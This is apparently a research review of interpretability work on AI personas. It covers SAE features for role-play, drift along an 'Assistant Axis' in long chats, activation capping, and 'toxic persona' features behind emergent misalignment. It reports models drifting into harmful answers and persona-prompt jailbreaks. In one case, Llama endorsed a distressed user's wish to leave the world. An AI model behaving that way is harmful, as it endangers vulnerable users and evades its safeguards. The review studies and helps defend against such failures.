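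These controls rule out features that respond to the literal phrase "You are", but not features that respond to the role's description, since "You're a dog named Poppy" still contains the word "dog". A useful control would keep the model in the Assistant role and have the user talk about her dog. The researchers also didn't apply the wording filter to features at pronouns.

For the steering test they added each feature's direction at every token:

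$$\mathbf{x}^{(t)} \leftarrow \mathbf{x}^{(t)} + \alpha\, m_i\, \mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \alpha = \pm 2,$$

where $m_i$ is the highest strength the feature reached anywhere in the data. They used 12 new prompts, four for each setting, and sampled three outputs per prompt in each direction. A language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, compared the 72 steered outputs with 36 unsteered ones, named the most coherent effect and listed the outputs that showed it. A feature passed if at least 10 of 12 outputs showed the effect in at least two of the six combinations of setting and direction.

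Human annotators checked 191 outputs from 25 features. Measured against the first annotator, the judge found 98% of the real effects, and 90% of those it reported were real. However, the annotators saw the judge's description of the effect and checked whether the outputs fit it, which is easier than arriving at the same description independently.

Passing the steering test means little by itself, because 36 of 50 random directions at layer 9 also passed. The real features differ from random directions in the kind of effect they have. Most random directions had no single effect across settings, and none of the 86 that passed across all layers made the output more like the Assistant. Three or four would be expected to do so if random directions had this effect as often as the real features.

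### What the roles keep from the Assistant

Fifteen of the 529 features make the Assistant appear when the researchers steer them up. Some make the character the model is playing behave like the Assistant, for instance by asking whether there are any questions. Others make the character describe itself as an AI. The table shows how often some of these fifteen features fire without steering.

| Feature (layer) | Effect of steering it up | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Stories |
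|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1697 (9) | Becomes an overeager assistant | 83% | 7% | 17% | 2% | 11% | 2% |
| 2575 (9) | Describes itself as an AI | 95% | 74% | 77% | 99% | 47% | 21% |
| 143 (17) | Comforts the user | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 972 (17) | Asks whether there are questions | 85% | 90% | 100% | 61% | 9% | 0% |
| 2439 (17) | Offers help and a chat | 85% | 8% | 29% | 69% | 14% | 0% |
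| 794 (22) | Says it is Gemma, made by Google | 86% | 11% | 22% | 68% | 28% | 0% |

On average, the features for Assistant-like behaviour fire in 82% of Assistant samples, 57% of role samples and almost no stories. The wider set of surviving features follows the same pattern. Danilov and colleagues count a feature as present in a setting if its share of activation there is at least half of its largest share. By this count, over the three layers, the Assistant has 98 features in common with the roles and only 12 with the stories.

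They call what the roles retain an Assistant-associated core, but I think "core" is too strong for some of it. Feature 143 is active in almost every conversation, but almost all of those conversations involve an emotional user, so the feature may be active for any character who responds to someone's feelings, including a kind janitor. Feature 2575 is better evidence. It fires in 74% of the janitor's samples, and playing a janitor doesn't call for a feature that makes the model describe itself as an AI. However, that description of the feature is based on the effects of strong steering, which don't establish what the feature responds to when it fires on its own.

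The uniformity filter is also part of the reason the core is missing in stories. If feature 143 had fired in even a quarter of the stories, the filter would have classed it as generic and excluded it from the table. The filter has less effect on features whose rates differ between roles. Feature 2439 would have passed even if it had fired in half the stories, so the filter does not explain why it is almost absent from them.

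The settings also differ in a way that has little to do with character. When the model plays a role, it talks to the user, while a story mostly describes people who aren't talking to her, so offers of help don't belong in it. The researchers used different characters in the two settings to avoid inflating the overlap. A closer comparison would have the model speak as Poppy in one sample and write a story about Poppy in another.

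Steering four of the fifteen features, all at layer 9, makes the model drop its role and comment as the Assistant instead. When the researchers steered one of them up and asked the model to be Lyra, an elven archivist, the model began to discuss how Lyra's personality works. However, these four features aren't mainly active when the Assistant is speaking. The one that disrupted Lyra is active in every story and in none of the other samples. The effect of steering a feature can therefore be misleading about when the model uses it.

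Three of the four also brought the Assistant back after a role had already given a reply, but only if the steering covered part of a later user message. This suggests that a role may last because the model determines which character will speak next while it reads each user message, and so sets the role up again for each reply.

### What makes one role different from another

The five speakers look much alike at layer 9. Each has 53% to 58% of the layer's surviving features, compared with 26% to 35% at layer 22. The number of features that all five share falls from 24 to 9.

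Most of the difference comes from Tone features, which change the manner of speech, making it gritty or childlike, and Concept features, which bring in a field of related things, such as machinery or teaching. Layer 9 has 5 Tone and 2 Concept features, layer 17 has 48 and 24, and layer 22 has 36 and 42. By layer 17, Jamy has "hard work" and "gritty", Jane has "teacher" and "friendly", the robot has "robots" and "mechanism", and Poppy has "young child" and "childlike".

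Jane, the teacher, shares the most Tone and Concept features with the Assistant, about twice as many as expected by chance at layers 17 and 22. The robot shares the fewest at layer 22, though several of the features for being an AI are strongest in the robot. So the Assistant resembles Jane in manner, but the model represents it as an AI, like the robot.

Features for gritty speech, hard work, greetings and an accent from the American South together represent the character Jamy, and no single feature represents him alone. Luo and colleagues similarly found that the subject of a text is spread over groups of features.

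Some of these features may track a topic rather than the character. The word "dog" appears in all of Poppy's prompts and few others, so a feature for dogs would look specific to Poppy whether or not the model represents itself as a dog. Tone features are harder to explain this way because nothing in the prompt is written in a childlike tone.

Most of the increase in surviving features in the later layers comes from the last line break before the reply, where the count rises from 18 at layer 9 to 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22. The model seems to assemble much of the role just before it replies. The researchers followed only a few of these features over whole samples, so it is unknown whether the rest stay active afterwards.

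### A switch and a continuous signal

Negatively steering 11 of the 92 features for vivid, literary prose makes the output more like the Assistant. Two of these, features 4360 and 133 at layer 9, separate the Assistant from the roles especially well. Danilov and colleagues treat them as parts of what they call *Immersive Simulation Mode*, in which the model speaks as a character. Outside this mode, it speaks like an Assistant attempting a character.

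The table gives the share of samples in which each feature fires at least once, and its average peak strength in those samples. In "continued" stories, the model carried on from a supplied opening.

| | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Requested stories | Continued stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4360: samples | 7.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 90.8% | 96.7% | 100% | 20.5% |
| 4360: peak strength | 52 | 63 | 70 | 58 | 55 | 86 | 45 |
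| 133: samples | 4.3% | 100% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 133: peak strength | 68 | 341 | 202 | 231 | 210 | 331 | 278 |

Feature 4360 seems to mark the start of a requested performance. It fires on only 1% to 3% of tokens, mostly at the line break just before the reply, and it usually doesn't fire when the model continues a story that nobody asked for. When it does fire, its strength is roughly the same whoever is speaking.

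Feature 133 stays active over continuous stretches of a character's speech, which make up 21% to 43% of tokens. Its strength varies more, and it is equally common in continued and requested stories.

Steering either feature 133 or feature 4360 changes the output, and 133 has the larger effect. Without steering, Lyra adjusts her spectacles, smooths her velvet robe and introduces herself like a character in a fantasy novel. With 133 turned down, she says, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." With 4360 turned down, she loses the stage directions but still speaks in a grand style.

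Feature 4360 best fits fetching, one of the three ways a state can last. The model would store the fact that it is about to perform at the line break. Feature 133 fits restating, because it stays active while the character speaks, and it is the closest in this study to a continuously active persona feature.

Features 4360 and 133 are both at layer 9, and attention at that layer can use only earlier tokens' activations from before the layer. So 4360 can't directly turn on 133 later in the reply. It could do so indirectly, through the words the model goes on to write, or both features could depend on a signal from an earlier layer.

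The steering also doesn't show that the model retrieves information from the line break, because the researchers steered all tokens at once. A more direct test would be to remove feature 4360 at the line break alone and check whether the reply falls out of character. In a preliminary check by Danilov and colleagues, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked it to. They suggest that related features compensate, or that the model recomputes the same information from another token. The second explanation is close to rereading. The model may not depend on either feature as long as "You are a dog named Poppy" remains in the context.

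The difference between the two features also affects which methods would find them. Feature 4360 would look fleeting in a token-by-token count even if it fired before every reply in a long chat, and averaging over a turn would nearly erase it. Feature 133 would still show up after averaging, but a filter that removes dense features could discard it in data made up of role-play.

Neither feature identifies the character. Both are on for the janitor, the robot and the dog, so they would presumably be on for the sailor too, without distinguishing him from the others. Feature 133 doesn't track the assignment of a role very well either. It is off in more than half of Jane's samples, though the model has the same kind of instruction for Jane as for Jamy. It seems to track a theatrical way of speaking, which a schoolteacher often doesn't use. Turning it up in Lyra's introduction changed her "I"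 to "she" and added a description of her fingers tracing the silver on a book's spine, which is more a narrator's voice than a character's. If 133 does track theatrical speech, it might turn off whenever the sailor explains deposit law in plain terms.

However, feature 133 can also activate when nobody has assigned the model a role, so it doesn't only reflect role prompts. Among Assistant samples, it activated most often when users expressed stress (up to 23% of samples) or anger (up to 16%). It also activated in about 6% of playful samples. In one, a user asked the "wise digital oracle" to settle a quarrel over a shared drive, and the model's reply began by describing itself adjusting its digital spectacles. With the feature turned down, the model gave an ordinary helpful reply. Steering doesn't always have such a clear effect. When a user felt overwhelmed by choosing a yoga mat, the replies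 with and without steering both began by telling her to breathe.

### Short replies, strong steering and a second model

All of these results come from the first fifty tokens of a single reply, enough for a stage direction and a greeting. Characters are probably at their most theatrical there, so feature 133 could fade by the third paragraph. No sample has the user tell the model to drop the role, so the study doesn't show whether these features become less active when the persona changes. Danilov and colleagues tracked the immersive features over ten-turn chats in a small pilot, in which the model always began as the Assistant.

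The researchers steered each feature at twice the highest value it reached without steering. They chose that strength so that a judge could recognise the effects, and they say it takes the model outside its normal range. They also ran a gentler test on the 11 literary features whose suppression brings back the Assistant. They averaged activations over replies to 40 neutral prompts, with and without a role, and used the difference as a scale from the Assistant to the roles. The Assistant Axis, a better-known direction in activation space, is based on the same idea. The researchers then steered at a quarter or a half of a typical peak and measured how far the model moved along the scale.

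Steering along any direction partly aligned with the scale will produce some movement. This part was estimated from 40 random SAE features and subtracted. At the layer where each feature had its largest effect, the remaining gap between positive and negative steering was 1.0 to 3.7 times the standard deviation among the random features. The sign of the effect was consistent across prompts, with $p < 10^{-6}$ at most layers. Gaps near the top of that range are hard to dismiss, but a gap of one standard deviation is not unusual for a random feature, and choosing each feature's best layer inflates the figures.

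The group repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using SAEs trained by other researchers. Features for the Assistant's identity and behaviour fired in 74% of Assistant samples on average, 56% of role samples and at most 0.1% of stories. The speakers again diverged in later layers, and the number of features they all share fell from 45 to 10. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to Gemma. But the repeat used the same messages and filters, so it can't resolve the doubts about emotional users or about how the filter treats stories.

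The immersive features carried over only partly to Llama, which has one clear feature of this type, at layer 15. It fires at the boundary before the model's turn, in none of the Assistant samples, at least 99.8% of samples for every role, and 86% of continued stories. Llama therefore has a counterpart to the switch, but the evidence for a feature that stays on while a character speaks comes only from Gemma.

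### Other searches for persona features

Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* reports less sharing between characters. It compares eight personas in Gemma-2-2B by tracing which SAE features contribute to the output under each. On average, the features two personas shared made up 21.3% of all the features that either one used. If both personas use the same number of features, each shares about 35% of its features with the other. Each persona also had between 620 and 1,369 features unique to it, concentrated in layers 21 to 24.

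This contradicts the Assistant core less than it may seem to, because those layers are near the model's output, and Danilov and colleagues also found the least overlap between speakers in the later layers. But features so close to the output may represent the words a persona is about to use. The 21.3% is also hard to judge without knowing how much two prompts for the same persona would overlap. Murugan reports that turning up a persona's own features at strengths of 1.0 to 1.5 reliably transforms the output. With hundreds of features to choose from, this is weak evidence about any one of them.

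Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, tried to change the Big Five personality traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each trait, they used contrastive prompts and an SAE at layer 19 to find the features that differed most. They then searched for the number of features and the steering strength that best expressed the trait without hurting the model's score on a general knowledge test.

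Judges read pairs of journal posts, one steered and one not, and picked the one with more of the trait. Courtis and Hu counted a pair as a success if the judges chose correctly more than 80% of the time. For conscientiousness, 94% of pairs were successes with language models as judges and 98% with people, and the rates for neuroticism were almost as high. Extraversion and agreeableness were in between. Openness had the lowest rates, 50% with language models and 30% with people. It also needed the most trait-raising features, 25, while extraversion needed 9. Above a steering strength of about 20, the text began to lose coherence.

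Topic is a confound here too. The steered post for conscientiousness describes sitting with a coffee and staring at spreadsheets. The judges' definition of the trait included "work-related experiences", so a post about office work could win even if its writer didn't seem conscientious. The two authors accept that the model is producing language associated with a trait and doesn't necessarily have more of the trait in a psychologist's sense. Each post is also a single piece of writing, so the experiment doesn't test whether a steered trait would last through a conversation.

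Personality features seem to fire in two patterns, similar to those of features 133 and 4360. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports that some fire across words related to the trait, and others fire at conjunctions, commas and full stops. The second pattern fits the other evidence that models store summaries at punctuation.

A small case from Anthropic suggests how the model might combine a role with the Assistant character. Kauvar (2025), in an earlier *Circuits Updates*, told Claude Haiku 3.5 it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When told it was a graduate student, it answered correctly. Kauvar traced the childish reply from features for preschool-age children, through features for role-playing as a child, to a higher chance of "I don't know". Some of the features responded to a child speaking,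 and others to the Assistant playing a part on instruction. Turning up one of the child-speech features, with no role in the prompt, made the model say it was five years old. The case covers a single prompt, and Kauvar presents the finding as preliminary.

Demir (2026) found a similar division in a much larger Gemma model, with 27 billion parameters. She described many roles by their SAE features and identified the direction along which the roles differed most. Assistant-like roles were at one end and theatrical ones at the other.

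## How the model's persona changes over many turns

Danilov and colleagues found their immersive features in the first fifty tokens of single replies, so those results can't show whether a persona shifts during a conversation. Researchers who track personas from turn to turn have mostly used single directions in activation space rather than SAE features. Most SAE features are inactive at any given token, but projecting onto a direction gives a number for every token, even when the text is unrelated to the persona.

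### From trait directions to an Assistant Axis

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. Each vector is a direction in the model's activations for one trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. It equals the model's average activation when it shows the trait minus its average when it doesn't. Projecting a new reply's activations onto the vector measures the trait, and adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait.

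Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the idea to whole characters. They had three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions. A language model judged how fully each answer took on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of the answers that passed, which gave a vector $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_k$ for each role $k$. The same questions without a role gave a vector for the default Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between that vector and the mean of the $K$ fully played roles:

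$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\mathrm{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{\mathbf{x}}_k .$$

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its average activation onto $\mathbf{v}$. A high value means the reply resembles the Assistant's.

The axis also lies close to the direction along which the role vectors differ most. In all three models, that direction has fantastical characters at one end and roles like reviewer and consultant at the other. The default Assistant is only 3% of the way in from the end of the range, compared with at least 27% on the other leading directions of variation. So these models seem to distinguish characters mainly by how much they resemble the Assistant, at least among the 275 the researchers chose.

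Steering along the axis changes who the model claims to be. When told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen answered without steering that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma.

However, distance from the Assistant alone can't identify a character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but Lu and colleagues found that the demon gives harmful answers more often. The gruff sailor in the sample chat could be at the same distance as either of them.

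### Which chats cause drift

Lu and colleagues looked for drift by having a second language model play the user in chats of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 chats in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The model under test had no system prompt, so it began every chat as the Assistant.

The projection has no natural unit, so the best way to describe the size of the drift is to compare different kinds of chat. In coding and writing chats, replies moved slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy chats, they moved towards the role-playing end and finished with much lower projections than in coding and writing. The pattern held for all three models, whichever of three models played the user.

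Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model's replies close to its Assistant persona. Replies were far from that persona after users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience is like, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful. Disclosures like one user's message that her hands had shaken through a pottery class had this effect even though they were not jailbreak attempts.

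Models are also more likely to give harmful answers when their replies are further from the Assistant. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Qwen and the other models a role and a harmless question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. They used 2,750 first turns, each followed by the same 440 harmful questions. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. First replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

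In the most serious case study, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. The model was careful at first, then claimed a special relationship with the user, and finally endorsed a wish to leave the world behind. Its position fell slowly over the chat.

The axis may partly measure a reply's style. Comforting someone takes different words from fixing a test suite, even if the same helpful Assistant does both. Lu and colleagues used the same questions for every role, which controls for topic but not for the style of the answers. A fairer test would check whether the axis separates replies to the same painful disclosure when some are in the Assistant's voice and others in another character's.

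A personal blog post, *Trait Vectors and Tonal Mimicry in Multi-Turn Conversations*, found a similar link between the user's tone and individual traits in Qwen3-14B. A simulated user became steadily more cheerful, cynical, depressed or sadistic, in two chats for each of three opening topics. The model's replies moved towards cheerfulness with the cheerful user and, after about three turns, towards cynicism with the cynical one. With the depressed user, a caring direction was prominent instead, so the model doesn't just copy the user's tone. The post covers only a handful of chats, and its trait directions overlap heavily. For example, "disgusted" and "annoyed" have a cosine similarity of 0.89.

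### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues tried to stop drift by *activation capping*, which leaves the activations alone until they fall too far towards the role-playing end. At a given layer, capping replaces the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}\,\min\left(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x} - \tau,\; 0\right),$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ now has length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 3 and a token's position is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 1, the minimum is $-2$, so the formula adds $2\mathbf{v}$ and the position becomes 3. Everything at right angles to the axis stays as it was.

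Capping one layer had little useful effect, so the researchers capped eight adjacent layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama, in the middle to late part of each model. They took the Assistant and role-player answers used to compute the axis and set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of their positions along it. This is roughly the position of an average Assistant answer. Many ordinary Assistant tokens must fall below that average, so the cap probably alters some activations in chats that haven't drifted.

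Without capping, prompts that assigned a harmful persona succeeded 65% to 88% of the time across the three models. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. These jailbreaks each used a single prompt. The evidence on gradual drift comes from case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on. Llama's capped replies treated one user's suicidal statements as signs of serious distress, and Qwen's no longer encouraged another user's belief that he was uncovering a new kind of mind.

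Capping therefore shows that the axis affects behaviour in these chats, but not that the model keeps a persona which the cap holds in place. Raising the projection at every token would favour Assistant-like wording whether or not the model kept one.

### Looking for the drift in SAE features

An SAE makes it possible to split a reply's position into contributions from separate features. If the SAE rebuilds the activation well, then

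$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i).$$

A fall of 6 along the axis could come from one feature with $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i = 0.6$ losing 10 in strength. It could also come from sixty features that each contribute 0.1 less, or from a different set of features in each turn. Researchers could follow a single persona feature through the chat only in the first case.

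Danilov and colleagues ran a pilot of 24 chats on each of two small models, following one such candidate in each model. Half of the chats began with an emotional message and half with a neutral one. Another language model played the user for ten turns and kept up the emotional tone of the opening message.

| | Gemma-3-4B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | 133, active during a character's speech | 101460, active just before the reply |
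| Emotional chats, first turn | Close to its later level | Zero |
| Emotional chats, later turns | Little change; 72% of the role-play average over all turns | Reaches the role-play average by turn four, then levels off |
| Neutral chats | 0.9% of the role-play average | Negligible |

The role-play average is the feature's mean strength when the model plays an assigned character. Llama's emotional and neutral chats differed significantly from the second turn on, after correction for repeated tests, and Gemma's differed from the first turn on.

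Gemma's immediate response is partly due to how the researchers chose the prompts. Six had already made Gemma theatrical in the earlier single-reply experiment, and the other six had strongly activated its immersive features. Llama's feature had never fired in that experiment's Assistant samples, so this selection couldn't have favoured it, which makes its rise over four turns more informative than Gemma's response.

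That rise is an average over twelve chats, however, so the change within each chat may have been abrupt. If the feature switched fully on in three chats at turn two, in four more at turn three and in the last five at turn four, the average would rise from 25% to 58% to 100%, even though no single chat changed gradually. For Gemma, the researchers recorded the highest activation in each reply, so a steady value across turns could come from a few theatrical tokens in each one.

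The behaviour also didn't always match the feature. In three of Llama's emotional chats, the model kept repeating safety refusals instead of speaking theatrically. Danilov and colleagues suggest that other mechanisms, perhaps those for refusal, can override the immersive state. They relate the rise in Llama to drift along the Assistant Axis, but establishing that link would require projecting the same replies onto the axis.

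Demir combined the two methods in Persona Explorer, an exploratory project from a five-week course. She ran the drift transcripts from the Assistant Axis work through Gemma 3 27B and an SAE at layer 40 with about 65,000 features. Her interface shows how far each turn lies along an "assistantness" direction in SAE feature space, and lets users inspect individual features and tokens. Demir reports that some turns visibly move away from the Assistant-like end.

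This is a useful check that drift still appears in SAE features. But her direction is a weighted combination of many features, so its movement doesn't mean that any single feature tracks the persona. Gemma 3 27B also wasn't in the original study, so it was processing replies written by other models.

### When a direction's label stops fitting

Tracking a signal over a long chat assumes that it means the same thing at turn forty as at turn one. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for a direction that separates true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B.

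They used yes/no questions, supplied both answers, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They summarised the result as a margin over a set of questions,

$$\sum_q \left[\phi(q, a_q^{\mathrm{true}}) - \phi(q, a_q^{\mathrm{false}})\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score for an answer. A positive margin means that the true answers score higher. A simple probe of this kind failed quickly. After a prompt announcing "opposite day" and two examples of false answers, the margin turned negative. So the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the training data and obtained a direction that picked out the true answer there as well.

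Gemma then read two conversations that it hadn't written. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model praises the power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but turned negative for questions on the subject of the conversation, so false answers now scored higher than true ones. The table gives the share of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly.

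| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness chat | After the chakra chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The change seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When Gemma read a script in which two models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Two science fiction stories, presented as if the model had written them on request, had much weaker effects. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar but milder reversal in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and little change in the 4-billion-parameter version, the size Danilov and colleagues studied.

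Lampinen and colleagues take this as a warning for SAEs, whose users usually assume that a feature keeps its meaning throughout a text. The probe results are also consistent with a less drastic reading, in which the direction always meant something like "true according to the current speaker". A character who believes in chakras still knows that sound doesn't cross a vacuum, and someone playing opposite day knows the real answers. The label "factual" would then have been wrong from the start, though nobody could have noticed in short chats with the Assistant. A sailor feature could also depend on who is speaking without anyone noticing.

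The steering results are harder to explain this way. Steering with a related direction, read just before the answer, normally pushed Gemma towards "Yes". It still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it pushed Gemma towards "No". Anyone who steers a persona feature would therefore need to test it late in a chat as well as at the start.

None of these directions is an SAE feature, and a probe can combine several features. For example, one feature could represent the Assistant's view of a question and another a mystic's view, and each could keep a fixed meaning while their combination reversed. Running an SAE over the same conversations would show whether individual features change meaning or whether different features are just active at different times.

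The emotion directions of Sofroniew and colleagues have the opposite weakness, because their meaning seems stable but their activations don't last. In one check, a user reports taking a painkiller for back pain. Changing only the stated dose from safe to dangerous changed the activations along the emotion directions, so these directions respond to what the sentence implies and not just to its wording.

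These directions were computed from averages that ran from the fiftieth token of each story to its end, which should favour emotions that last through the story. Even so, the directions were strongest where the text expressed or implied the emotion. Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis also come from averages over long passages, so the same could be true of them.

### A stored state or a fresh response

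If the model retrieves a persona it stored at earlier tokens, drift is roughly what it appears to be, a lasting shift inside the model from the Assistant towards another character. If the model instead infers the persona again from the whole conversation at each reply, the persona changes only because the conversation has grown.

The text of a conversation can drift by itself, so a slow drift in persona isn't evidence of a stored state. A warm reply from the model prompts a more intimate message from the user, which prompts a warmer reply. In the neutral chats of *Trait Vectors and Tonal Mimicry*, the assistant settled into a cheerful tone, and the simulated user then became more cheerful too.

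Lu and colleagues conclude that the position of a model's reply depends mostly on the latest user message and much less on where the model was before. They represented each of 15,000 user messages by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and used it to predict the position of the next reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position but only 10% of the variance in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. They add that the message itself depends on the conversation so far.

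The two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In a simple model of drift, the position of reply $t$ is

$$p_t = a\,p_{t-1} + (1-a)\,g_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is the position that the latest message would produce by itself and $a$ is the share carried over from the previous reply. With $a = 0$ every response is fresh. Messages within one chat resemble each other, so suppose that $g_t$ and $g_{t-1}$ have a correlation of 0.9, and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further turn. An ideal predictor that knows only the latest message would then get these results:

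| Share carried over, $a$ | Variance in position explained | Variance in change explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 32% |

Even when half of the previous position carries over, the latest message explains most of the position and little of the change. If there is enough random variation between replies to lower the middle column to 65% in every row, the last column falls to 1% or 2% throughout. A high figure for position and a low one for change can therefore occur even with considerable carry-over. Adding the previous position to the regression would be more informative, because it would show how much that position matters once the message is known.

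Quick reversals are better evidence that the model responds afresh at each turn. In the argument about consciousness, the factuality margin changed with every speaker. In the sadistic chats, the model's mirroring collapsed at the eighth turn, when the user wanted to hurt someone and the model objected. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that emotion activations at the last token before a reply predict those in the reply, which is consistent with the model setting its manner anew before each reply.

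Earlier turns still have some effect alongside the latest message. Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its own answers. The margin moved back towards the truth but stayed below zero. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, Qwen played a broker who deals in inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved it further from the Assistant, and requests for explanations brought it back. After enough explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. The model could produce both results just by rereading the earlier turns.

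Gemma's factuality margin changed in much the same way whether it had taken part in the consciousness chat or only read a transcript, so the change doesn't depend on the model having chosen the words itself. Replaying a conversation can't settle whether the change involves a stored state, because a transformer computes and stores activations for every token it reads. A replayed transcript could therefore create such a state just as a live chat could.

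An experimenter could measure how much the earlier conversation affects the persona by changing the history and keeping the last message the same, for instance by putting the tenth message of a drifted therapy chat at the end of a coding chat. Lu and colleagues' test with harmful second questions has roughly this form, but the role instruction was still in the context, so the model could reread it. Earlier work by Li and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues summarise, found that personas set by a system prompt weaken within a few turns as the model attends less to the prompt. This weakening would be expected if the persona depends on rereading the prompt.

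An experiment that separates storage from rereading has to change what the model stored while keeping the text fixed. It could start with a drifted chat up to the tenth user message, cap the activations in only the first nine turns, and let the model write its tenth reply. If the reply returned to the Assistant persona, the drift would depend on stored information about the persona. If the reply was just as far from the Assistant as before, the model could be recovering the persona from the text or from layers that the cap didn't reach. Lu and colleagues capped activations at every token and let the model write new replies throughout, so the text and the stored activations changed together.

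In the closest existing test, Danilov and colleagues brought the Assistant persona back in the middle of a role-play, but only when they steered part of a later user message. Changing the activations of earlier turns alone apparently wasn't enough. This favours the view that the model recomputes who is speaking at each turn, but the evidence comes from only three features in a 4-billion-parameter model under very strong steering.

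## Misaligned-persona features after narrow fine-tuning

When a persona drifts during a chat, only the conversation changes, not the model's weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights, so it can give a model a different character before the user has typed anything.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This is *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes another case, in which researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the fine-tuned model first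 suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, while the original model first suggested freelance work.

Bad car advice and bank robbery have little in common as subjects, but the same sort of character might recommend both. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character among GPT-4o's SAE features. (This is a different group from the one behind *Beyond Token Scale*.)

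### Ranking features by how much they rise

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the base model, the version of GPT-4o before chat training, because they suspected that the relevant features form during pre-training. The SAE takes activations from the middle layer and has 2.1 million features, 64 of which are active per token. They then applied it to the chat model and its fine-tuned copies.

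Each copy of the model was fine-tuned on 6,000 questions and answers about one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The training answers were correct for some copies, obviously wrong for some and subtly wrong for others. One subtly wrong answer recommends taking a daily aspirin before the sauna to prevent nosebleeds.

To measure misalignment, the researchers sent the original GPT-4o and each fine-tuned copy 44 messages, including "hey I feel bored" and a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model judged what share of the answers showed an intent to harm or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The original scored 0%, a copy trained on subtly wrong health advice scored 61.5%, and one trained on insecure code scored 17.7%.

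The search for features used *model diffing*, which compares a model's features before and after fine-tuning. For each feature $i$, it computes

$$\Delta_i = \operatorname{mean}_t f_i^{(t)}(\text{fine-tuned}) - \operatorname{mean}_t f_i^{(t)}(\text{original}),$$

where the means run over the tokens of the test conversations, leaving out the system message. The researchers averaged this rise over nine misaligned copies and numbered the features by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

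A feature can become more active after fine-tuning without causing misalignment, for example because the model was fine-tuned on a different answer format. So the researchers steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 with the strongest effect. They then tuned the steering strength for each one, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent, and selected the ten features that most increased misalignment. Subtracting these features from the misaligned fine-tuned models also reduced their misalignment.

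### The toxic persona and the sarcastic ones

Latent #10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, increased misalignment the most. In web text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Examples include a transcript of two German airmen laughing about their raids in the Second World War and fan fiction in which a girl schemes to make the hero marry her. In chats, it fires most on jailbreak prompts and on passages that users have flagged as offensive.

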